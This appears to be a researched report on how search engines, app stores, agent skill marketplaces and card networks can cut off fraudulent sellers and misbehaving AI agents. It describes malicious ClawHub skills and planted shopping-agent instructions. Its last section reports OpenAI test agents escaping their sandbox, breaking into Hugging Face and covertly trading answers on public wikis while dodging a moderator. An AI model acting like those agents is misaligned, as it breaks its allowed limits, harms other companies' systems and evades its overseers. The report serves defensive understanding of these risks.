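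Wang and colleagues could see one fake Chanel shop's traffic directly because it had left its visitor statistics open to the public. The shop moved between three domains during the summer of 2014. When lawyers seized the first on 11 July, the doorways were already sending shoppers to the second. The shop received 93,509 visits in July and August and made roughly one sale for every 151 visits, which suggests about 620 orders.

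These measurements are twelve years old and Google's defences have changed since, but domains and doorways are still easy to replace. For that reason, Wang and colleagues argue that search engines and brands should act against whole campaigns. They showed this was feasible with software that assigned pages to campaigns by looking for quirks in the pages' code. It was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% for random guessing. Network addresses were little help because many campaigns used shared hosting or services like Cloudflare.

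### Mass-produced pages

Generative AI has made web pages as easy to produce as domains are to register. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced rules against three practices: buying an expired domain to exploit its old reputation, mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings ("scaled content abuse"), and placing outsiders' pages on a respected site to borrow its ranking. The third rule has led to an EU inquiry into how Google treats publishers. Scaled content abuse includes AI-generated pages made to manipulate rankings (Google, 2024). Copying other sites' articles wholesale also counts, with or without AI.

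Google enforced the rule manually as well as with software, and Practical Ecommerce reported widespread manual penalties that month against sites with excessive AI-generated material. In April 2024, Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reported that the company's changes had together reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This figure is Google's own measurement of what searchers saw, and it doesn't measure how many penalised publishers gave up and how many started again elsewhere.

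### What demotion could do about agents

Demotion in search results works on anyone who needs strangers to find them, including some misbehaving agents. An agent that fills a site with invented product reviews needs readers, and one that runs a fraudulent shop needs customers. Google can demote these pages without knowing that an agent is responsible, because its rules apply to the pages themselves. Demotion could also make it harder to find sites that advertise agents for fraud and pages that plant instructions for visiting agents. An agent that uses a search engine to choose shops would then come across fewer pages with planted instructions.

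But penalties could come too slowly. Wang and colleagues noted that a seller could register a domain in minutes and get it ranked within about a day. Much of the remaining work was setting up shops and doorways, which an agent could do with little supervision. If a penalty takes weeks and a replacement takes hours, the seller loses little from each penalty.

Demotion in search results does not affect an agent that does not need an audience, such as one testing stolen card numbers at a shop's checkout, because the only site the search engine could demote is the victim's.

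### How app stores review, ban and disable

An app store has more control than a search engine, because developers need its permission before they can publish. Apple and Google check who the developer is, review each app before listing it, and can later remove the app or close the developer's account. Their latest yearly figures count slightly different things:

| Action in 2025 | Apple | Google |
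|---|---|---|
| Refused before publication | 2.09 million submissions | 1.75 million apps |
| Closed developer accounts | 193,035 | More than 80,000 |
| Removed published apps | 166,899 | Not in Google's summary |
| Stopped apps from outside the store | 2.9 million attempts to install or open them, in one month of 2026 | 266 million attempts to install them |

App stores mostly refuse apps for reasons other than crime. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* shows that reviewers rejected 23% of the 9.1 million submissions they examined. The most common grounds were in the performance category, and Apple later approved 387,087 of the rejected submissions. Removals also have mixed causes. Apple took down 166,899 apps, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps.

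Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Google Play, its Android store, and repeats checks after publication. The number of apps it blocked has fallen from 2.36 million in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. Bans have fallen faster, from 333,000 developer accounts in 2023 to 158,000 in 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google credits its defences with discouraging bad developers. But the number of blocked apps would also fall if its reviewers missed more, and Google gives no estimate of how many harmful apps get through.

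An approval applies to the app as the reviewer saw it. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for changing after approval. Typically, a developer submitted a harmless puzzle or calculator and later turned it into a tool for financial fraud. This weakness matters more for agents, because the developer of a hosted agent can change its model or instructions without submitting anything new to the store.

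Identity checks are meant to stop a banned developer from opening another account under another name. Apple refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025. Google already verifies developers on Google Play and said it would open verification to all Android developers in 2026, including those who distribute their apps elsewhere. Students and hobbyists can avoid the full check if they share an app with only a limited number of devices.

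App stores can demote apps as well as remove them. Apple kept nearly 7,800 deceptive apps out of its store's search results in 2025 and another 11,500 out of its charts.

When a store removes an app's listing, nobody new can download it, but the copies on people's phones keep working. To stop those, a company needs software on the device. Android has Google Play Protect, which scans installed apps and can warn the user or block an app. It found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. One of its features blocks the installation of an app from a browser or messaging service if the app requests permissions that fraudsters commonly abuse. Apple can likewise stop an iPhone from opening certain apps from illicit sources.

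Browser makers have similar control over extensions, the small programs that add features to a browser. Chrome and Firefox both have blocklists of harmful extensions and can disable a listed extension on computers where it is already running. In each case the company can do this because it makes the operating system or the browser, not just because it runs a store.

### Where agents get their add-ons

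Some agents already pass through these checks. An agent sold as a phone app needs approval from Apple or Google to enter their stores, and one that works as a browser extension usually comes from the browser maker's store. Users get add-ons for agents from newer, less strict places. One kind of add-on, a tool server, is a program that connects an agent to an outside service, such as a calendar or a database. Public registries list thousands of tool servers. Another kind, a skill, is a folder of instructions, often with a script that the agent runs.

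A skill can be as dangerous as an app, because the agent that follows it may have access to its user's files, passwords and accounts. How well users are protected depends on who sells the skill. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic began scanning the add-ons in its marketplace for malicious code in August 2026, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Anthropic tells smaller teams to read the code themselves.

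The best-documented failure happened at ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, describes OpenClaw as an agent that runs on the user's own machine and can execute commands, change files and send data over the network. In late January 2026 the security company Koi began to audit every skill on ClawHub. Koi (2026) found that 341 of the 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February it had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The share had fallen to under 8% because the marketplace was growing so quickly.

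Most of the malicious skills used the same trick. A skill offered to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet, and its professional-looking instructions listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to install first. On Windows this was a password-protected file, which kept antivirus software from scanning its contents. On a Mac the user had to paste a command into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. Another 29 skills used variations on "clawhub" as their names to catch people who mistyped it.

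A few skills were subtler. Two contained working code for searching a betting market, but a line hidden in the middle gave the attacker control of the computer. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

Counts of malicious skills vary widely. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 in an archived copy of ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to check by hand everything their software flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries, which confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious by observing their behaviour. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an analysis that attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publishers. The totals depend on which marketplaces the researchers examined, how much proof they required and whether they counted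 copies. Koi's 12% is better read as a measure of how thoroughly one campaign could flood a small, new marketplace than as the usual rate for agent skills.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains that a publisher needed only a single instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. One account published 677 of the 1,184 skills. Banning it would have removed more than half of them, but nothing tied the account to a verified person, so the publisher could have returned with a new account in a week. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to push their skills above legitimate ones, so the marketplace's ranking helped them find victims, much as Google's had helped the counterfeit sellers.

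### How ClawHub responded

Koi sent ClawHub its full list for removal. Within days, the marketplace had also begun to scan skills, as Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each new skill into one file and computes its SHA-256 hash, the same kind of fingerprint that Safe Browsing uses for addresses. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with that hash, ClawHub uses the existing verdict. Otherwise, ClawHub sends the whole skill to VirusTotal, and an AI model reads it and summarises what it actually does.

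ClawHub automatically approves skills judged harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily in case a harmless one has changed. OpenClaw acknowledged that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can misuse an agent through ordinary language that matches no known malware.

ClawHub can also hide listings, cancel the credentials that a publisher's programs use, and ban accounts. OpenClaw lets the owner of a hidden skill see what must change before the listing can return, which resembles Google's notices to site owners.

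The scans helped, but malicious skills with familiar tricks still got through. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026. The skills from the early campaigns had been removed or carried a warning, but Unit 42 found five other malicious skills that users could still download. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. The automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Palo Alto Networks sells tools against this threat, including Koi's, so both groups have a commercial interest in it.

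A third skill escaped detection because of its size. Its author had added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after the malicious command, and many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had exposed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One, presented as a financial adviser, contained instructions for the agent to recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. It fetched the list of about 60 products from the publisher's own site each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice without editing the skill that ClawHub had scanned. The other recruited agents into a scheme to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. In June ClawHub added screening by the chip maker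 NVIDIA.

As attackers kept adapting, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that the security company Zenity Labs had found attackers copying existing skills and adding malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but the number of victims may be far lower because attackers had faked download counts on ClawHub before.

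### Software that no store controls

Malicious skills often use malware hosted outside the store. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. In these cases ClawHub held only a harmless-looking wrapper, which it could delete, but it had no authority over the site that supplied the malware.

Deleting a skill doesn't undo the damage either. According to Unit 42, some skills scheduled a task on the victim's computer that kept contacting the attacker's server after the skill was gone. ClawHub has no equivalent of Play Protect on its users' machines. OpenClaw's policy is to announce publicly when malicious content has reached users, so that they can change their passwords and update their software themselves.

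Koi offers a partial substitute called Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones before installation and can also examine installed ones. It works like a small Safe Browsing for agents, but covers only people who install it.

The same skill may also be available in several places. *Context Matters* (2026) collected skills from three marketplaces and from GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code. Many skills appeared on more than one marketplace, and most were stored on GitHub, so the marketplaces served mainly as catalogues. If one marketplace delists such a skill, the others may still offer it and the original stays up. Deleting the original from GitHub would be more effective than delisting it from any one marketplace, but anyone who has already copied the folder can publish it again. Attackers also use code repositories directly. Palmer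 (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET has seen a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in these repositories.

Users don't need a marketplace, because OpenClaw can load a skill from a folder on their own computer. But VirusTotal notes that most people get their skills from ClawHub, and that habit gives the marketplace its power. The marketplace protects people who want a safe skill and would rather not search elsewhere, and they will usually be glad if it removes a bad one.

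Someone who wants an agent to test stolen cards doesn't need an app store. If ClawHub bans a skill that does this, the user can get the folder from a forum or have an AI model write a new one, then run it on a rented server that has no software from any store or phone maker. The threat of removal is much stronger against a company that sells an agent to the public, because the company needs the listing, the updates and the customers they bring.

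## How card networks and payment processors cut off a merchant or an agent

A counterfeit seller who loses a domain can replace it within minutes for a few dollars, but the new shop still needs a way to take customers' money, which online usually means accepting cards. Banks deal with the shops directly, and Visa and Mastercard hold each bank responsible for the shops it brings in.

### Why liability runs through the merchant's bank

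A card payment on these networks has at least five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain. Suppose a shopper buys a $60 pair of shoes online:

1. The shopper (the cardholder) enters a card number at the checkout.
2. The shop (the merchant) sends the number and the price to its own bank, called the acquirer.
3. The acquirer uses the card network to ask the shopper's bank, called the issuer, for approval.
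4. The issuer considers the amount, the shopper's funds, the acquirer and the merchant's line of business, then approves or declines.
5. About a day later, the issuer sends the money to the acquirer, which pays the shop.

If the shoes never arrive, the shopper can dispute the payment, often many months later. The merchant normally pays for the reversal, known as a chargeback. If the merchant has vanished, the acquirer has to pay.

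An acquirer is a chaperone in Kraakman's sense, but its own money is at risk, so it protects itself by charging risky sellers higher fees and requiring deposits. A low-risk retailer might pay less than 2% of each sale, while a payment company that takes on high-risk sellers might charge 10% or more. Such companies commonly hold back 10% of a seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller with sales of $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held at any one time, and can lose all of it after a complaint of criminal activity.

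### Monitoring, fines and termination

Networks start by counting complaints. Every month Visa calculates a ratio for acquirers and merchants under its Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). It covers payments made without the physical card, which includes online purchases. Visa (2025) defines it as follows:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

A purchase with a stolen card can count twice, once when the issuer reports the fraud and again when the cardholder disputes the charge. Above certain ratios Visa charges a fine for each case, at rates that PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) lists:

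| Status | Ratio | Fine per case |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer "above standard" | 0.5% to just under 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8 |
| Merchant "excessive" | 1.5% or more | $8 |

These thresholds apply in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region only in months with at least 1,500 cases. Visa checks individual merchants against the 1.5% limit when their acquirer is within its own limits.

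Suppose a shop settles 100,000 online Visa payments in a month and has 900 fraud reports and 700 disputes. Its ratio is 1,600 ÷ 100,000, or 1.6%, so it is over both the 1.5% limit and the 1,500-case minimum. The fine is 1,600 × $8, or $12,800. Before 1 April 2026, the limit was 2.2%, so the shop would not have been fined. Visa bills the acquirer, which may pass the fine on to the merchant, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

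A much smaller shop with 2,000 payments and 100 cases has a ratio of 5%, but too few cases for Visa to classify it as excessive. Its acquirer still has a reason to act, because those cases raise the acquirer's own ratio. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Visa’s VAMP framework raises stakes for acquirers and merchants* reports that many acquirers set stricter limits for merchants than Visa does. A small shop can therefore lose its account without reaching the level that triggers a fine.

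The next step is to close the merchant's account. An acquirer that does this for a serious reason, such as excessive fraud, reports the merchant to MATCH, a shared list that Mastercard runs. Other acquirers check the list before they accept a new merchant, but a match is only a warning, and they may still accept the merchant. MATCH also records the business's owners, so changing the company's name is not enough to avoid a match, though listing someone else as the owner might be. If an acquirer keeps breaking the rules, the network can bar it from serving merchants.

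Visa also monitors card testing, which it calls enumeration. A merchant exceeds the limit if it receives at least 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20% of its requests for approval. Visa requires acquirers to take steps to keep merchants below this limit. Unlike a search engine, Visa can therefore see when an agent tests stolen cards at a shop's checkout. But Visa puts pressure on the shop under attack, through the shop's bank, because those are the parties it has power over. The shop may add better checks, and the agent's operator can move to another shop.

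### Why spammers could not easily replace a bank

The strongest evidence for any chokepoint on the web comes from research on email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They picked out sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software, and traced the companies that registered the sites' domains and hosted their pages. Then they bought goods from the sellers and worked with their own card issuer to identify the banks that received the money.

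Researchers obtained payment details for 76 purchases, all made with Visa cards, and found that only 13 acquirers had handled them. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. The researchers did not buy from every site, so they assumed that sites in the same sales programme used the same bank. Their test purchases contradicted this only twice.

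A concentrated service is a chokepoint only if it is hard to replace. A single Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar from any of about 900 registrars. Hosting was even easier to replace, with thousands of legitimate providers and millions of hijacked computers available. Getting a new merchant account took days or weeks, because the seller had to satisfy a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor. The researchers found no middleman who would supply a working account in less than five days. Few banks would knowingly take such sellers, and a seller who left a bank could forfeit the money the bank had held back.

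The sellers' later behaviour fits this explanation. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks they used was new to the study.

The researchers proposed that American issuers refuse certain kinds of online payment to a list of banks that served spammers. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list, so it could change faster than a seller could open a new account. American issuers had already blocked some gambling payments similarly. The researchers acknowledged that the political obstacles would be considerable. Honest merchants in the same line of business at a listed bank would also lose sales.

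### What happened when brand owners complained

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and increased its fines. Brand owners also gained a faster way to complain. A company would buy a fake version of its product, and the card network would use the payment to identify the seller's bank, known as the acquirer, and demand that it act.

McCoy and colleagues, who included several of the *Click Trajectories* researchers, followed 40 sales programmes through this change, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders over about two years, and 429 succeeded. They also learned when brand owners had complained about particular merchant accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

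Sellers often opened new accounts. One pharmacy programme, PharmCash, lost an account at each of two banks after complaints in November 2011. It opened a replacement at each, lost both after another round of complaints, and moved to two Chinese banks. The researchers compared what happened after accounts fell out of use with and without a complaint:

| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
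|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in withheld revenue. Their effect on whether sellers stayed in business differed by product. For software, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints were followed by no further successful purchases, compared with 8 of the 44 without. For medicines, the figures were 4 of 32 with complaints and 26 of 141 without, so there is no sign in these figures that complaints put more pharmacies out of business.

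The numbers are small, and a Latvian bank used by software sellers collapsed at about the time the complaints began. But messages from the sellers support the finding on software. One programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed.

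The software campaign probably worked because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and then each new account. Any bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect a complaint within weeks. The pharmacy business was larger and more profitable, and brand owners pursued it less thoroughly.

Sellers tried several ways round the complaints:

- Some pharmacies phoned new customers or demanded photo identification to catch test buyers. This also drove away real ones, and one advertiser said that only about 10% of orders were going through.
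- Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their accounts, because only the owner of a brand could complain about it.
- Sellers disguised their business. At the start of the study, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the right category code, but by the end nearly 70% carried a wrong one, such as groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.
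- Others turned to bank transfers, PayPal or Bitcoin. For software sellers, at least, this failed by all accounts.

Bitcoin was a poor substitute for merchants who lost card payments because their customers wanted to pay by card. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that pressure through payment providers could also hamper services that sell attacks to knock websites offline. A business that rents out abusive agents to the public would be vulnerable to the same pressure. This pressure also works on sellers of lawful but unpopular material, so a card network's reasons for using it matter.

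### How agents identify themselves when they pay

An agent can pay by typing a card number into a checkout form, which looks to the card network like an ordinary online purchase. But many card issuers also check the buyer's device and behaviour, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons. An agent running in a data centre has no screen or typing rhythm, so the issuer may ask for a texted code or a fingerprint that the agent can't supply. This gives honest developers a reason to join the schemes that payment companies have built for agents.

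Most of these schemes replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only under conditions the user has approved in advance. A shop and a bank can then check a purchase against those conditions.

**Visa** launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare in October 2025 (Visa, 2025). An agent using the protocol gives the merchant a signature showing that Visa has approved the agent, data linking the agent to a particular customer, and a signed fingerprint of the payment details. Each signature works at only one merchant and for a limited time, so a thief can't reuse a copied signature elsewhere. Visa's wider system for agents gives each agent its own token. The user approves a purchase instruction with a passkey (a login credential stored on a phone or computer), and the instruction can be changed or cancelled later.

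**Mastercard** registers agents for its Agent Pay programme and issues Agentic Tokens. Each token ties a card to one agent, a permitted range of merchants and the user's conditions, according to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026). In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, which keeps a tamper-resistant record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. Mastercard is also testing a score that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment, which might help detect agents that never registered.

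Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for recording consent, while other companies move the money. Its Intent Mandate is a signed record of what the user wants, such as running shoes under $100, and its Cart Mandate covers the actual purchase. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

**Stablecoin payments** don't need a bank or card network. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed payment that settles at once. The signature proves that the payer controls the wallet, but not that a person agreed to the purchase.

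| System | What identifies the agent | What proves consent | Who can revoke access | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Visa-approved signature and token | Instruction approved with a passkey | The user can cancel the instruction; Visa can disqualify the provider | The cardholder answers for the agent; ordinary disputes remain |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registration and Agentic Token | The token's conditions and Verifiable Intent | The issuer can suspend the token | Ordinary dispute rules, with nothing specific to agents |
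| AP2 | Left to the companies using it | Signed mandates | Whoever issued the card or account behind the payment | Depends on the payment method |
| x402 | A wallet address | Only the wallet's signature | The user can empty the wallet; the stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze it | The payer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

Tokens make it possible to cut off an agent without cancelling the user's card, so the user can choose another agent. If Visa disqualifies a provider, the provider's agents lose access to Visa's agent payments at every shop, whereas Cloudflare can block an agent only at its own customers' sites.

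Narrow conditions also limit the damage from a hijacked agent. Suppose an attacker plants a review containing instructions for a shopping agent to buy a $200 gift card. The payment should fail if the user approved one pair of shoes from one shop for up to $100, but it might go through with valid signatures if the user told the agent to find "something nice" at any shop for up to $500. Mastercard concedes that credentials can be valid even when the purchase doesn't match what the user intended.

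Agent purchases are still new. In July 2026 Visa announced purchases by agents at four European merchants, involving more than 30 issuers. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet is open to American subscribers on the Pro plan, who must approve each payment with a check such as Face ID.

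### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Visa released its first detailed framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, describes the 24 October edition. The company that provides the agent must verify the cardholder's identity and get consent before the agent stores a card or acts on an instruction. Each instruction needs an expiry date, the agent may use only criteria set by the cardholder, and the order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

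The rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes the clause, under which the actions count "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". It gives the example of a user who allows travel purchases under $500 and gets the wrong flight. The card is valid, the purchase is within the limit and the airline has done nothing wrong.

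The October rules added no dispute procedure for agents, so Visa's clause doesn't settle what happens next. Neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public guide has a dispute category for an agent's mistake. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* points out that a customer might choose the nearest existing category, such as goods "not as agreed". The airline would then have to defend a choice it didn't make, without access to the agent's reasoning. If it loses, the dispute may also count towards its VAMP ratio, since Visa has no separate threshold for purchases by agents. That gives merchants a financial reason to turn away agents that make many mistakes, and perhaps agents in general.

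The law is also unsettled. As of November 2026, no law in force in the United States, the EU or Britain was written for purchases by agents:

- For American debit cards, a payment is unauthorised if someone else made it without the consumer's actual authority. Under the regulator's official interpretation, a consumer who lends a card to a relative is fully liable if the relative overspends, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. Nobody has established whether an agent counts as such a person.
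- For American credit cards, the test also includes implied and apparent authority. If the use was unauthorised, the cardholder's liability is at most $50.
- Britain's Treasury asked whether its rules on consent and liability needed to change. Its consultation closed on 6 October, and it had not published a response by mid-November.
- The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Consumers could choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, some purchases or none. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to the proposal.

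American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The company that bears the cost can therefore refuse to register an unreliable agent. Under Visa's rules, the provider risks disqualification, but Chargeflow's summary lists no per-case fines like those on acquirers. Those fines give an acquirer a reason to correct a merchant long before anyone considers expulsion. A provider has less reason to prevent mistakes when its cardholders pay for them, although it could still lose customers.

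### Where the networks' reach ends

An agent that posts fake reviews or fills a shop's baskets with stock nobody means to buy submits no payment for a card network to approve. If the agent's developer or operator has another business that depends on card payments, a network could threaten to cut that business off, but it would need evidence from outside the payment system. A criminal who uses an agent to test stolen cards sends transactions through the network, but has no reason to register the agent or use a token. Disqualification is therefore most effective against agents whose makers want to be recognised.

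Stablecoin payments also remove the acquirer. An x402 payment has no chargeback and no bank that would face higher fines as complaints increased. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that x402 handled more than 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026, though many may have been tiny.

FBT Gibbons notes that many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind transfers, but mostly do so at the request of a court or the police. A customer who received the wrong goods has no right to demand this. Payment companies can also add controls. Mastercard offers a service for automated payments that covers stablecoins and includes registered agents and enforced spending limits. But users and sellers have to choose that service, and a dishonest seller can insist on a plain stablecoin transfer.

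AgentValve is an attempt to limit losses in markets where anyone can register an agent and no company is in charge. On some blockchains, a seller can fake a good reputation for a few cents or less. AgentValve therefore relies on a network of trust in which each agent sets a money limit on its links to others. A payment works like this:

1. The buyer's agent looks for a chain of links to the seller with enough unused capacity. It may split the payment among several chains.
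2. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, checks the route. It then transfers the payment and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link used.
3. If the buyer reports a good or neutral result, the contract frees the capacity for later payments.
4. If the buyer reports a bad result, that capacity is gone for good.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to a fraudster, each with a $10 limit. The fraudster creates four fake sellers and links them to one another with $1,000 limits. Every payment from an honest agent to any of these sellers still has to cross one of the two $10 links, so the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk in total, however many fake sellers the fraudster creates.

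A malicious buyer could also attack the system by giving honest sellers bad reports and using up the capacity that other buyers need. AgentValve makes this expensive because the attacker must first make real payments to honest sellers and get good reports on those payments, and because the contract limits the length of each chain. If a chain can have at most *H* links, the attacker can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity among honest agents for each dollar it has paid to honest sellers. With a maximum of four links, that would be $3 for each dollar paid.

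Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, on a network derived from Ethereum transactions in 2026, and losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $50 purchase but too expensive for an agent paying a fraction of a cent to read a page.

AgentValve caps the honest agents' combined loss but doesn't return anyone's money, because the seller receives the payment before the buyer can judge the result. It also depends on a starting group of honest participants, called TrustRoots, who supply the first links. A new seller can get its first incoming link by paying a TrustRoot. Whoever selects the TrustRoots therefore acts as a gatekeeper, although the market was designed to work without one.

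## Detecting a misbehaving agent from outside

A gatekeeper can act against an agent only after someone notices what it is doing. In 2026 there was a run of incidents, most of them involving agents that AI companies were training or testing and that strayed onto other people's websites in search of answers to their tasks. These agents should have been easier to catch than a fraudster's, because no criminal had sent them and many left readable notes in public. Yet it often took months for anyone outside the company to identify the source of the strange traffic.

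### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and searched Hugging Face for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

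Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself within days. Its security software uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise, and several related warnings revealed the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company then used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

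Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents they were, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert inside OpenAI started an investigation, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Within a day of comparing records, the two companies concluded that the agents were probably OpenAI's. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

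OpenAI could have noticed much sooner. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board on an internal server and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the same kind of test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and fixed what they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the public internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

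The agents also used many other companies' services. They stored files in a stranger's account at one service and relayed traffic through a customer's program at Modal, a cloud host. Forman, Kharlov and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, examined public traces left by some 700 agents and found uploads to Docker Hub, a library of ready-made software, and Google searches for known flaws related to the test. Each of these services saw a small part of the attack, and according to the published accounts, none of them alerted anyone.

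### Message boards on other people's websites

DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers, with just 20 edits in the past decade. On 24 May 2026 AI agents began posting lists of links there. They were working on timed research questions and were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and removed the posts as spam, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Two weeks later the agents came back and made about 13,000 edits in a week, mostly to trade answers. When one agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it saved a copy under a name starting with ZZZ.

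Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, infer that the company had found the activity and intervened. The activity became public on 4 September, when the researchers published about 18,000 of the agents' posts, 15 weeks after the first post and almost 11 weeks after OpenAI's apparent discovery. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that the company then acknowledged the agents were its own.

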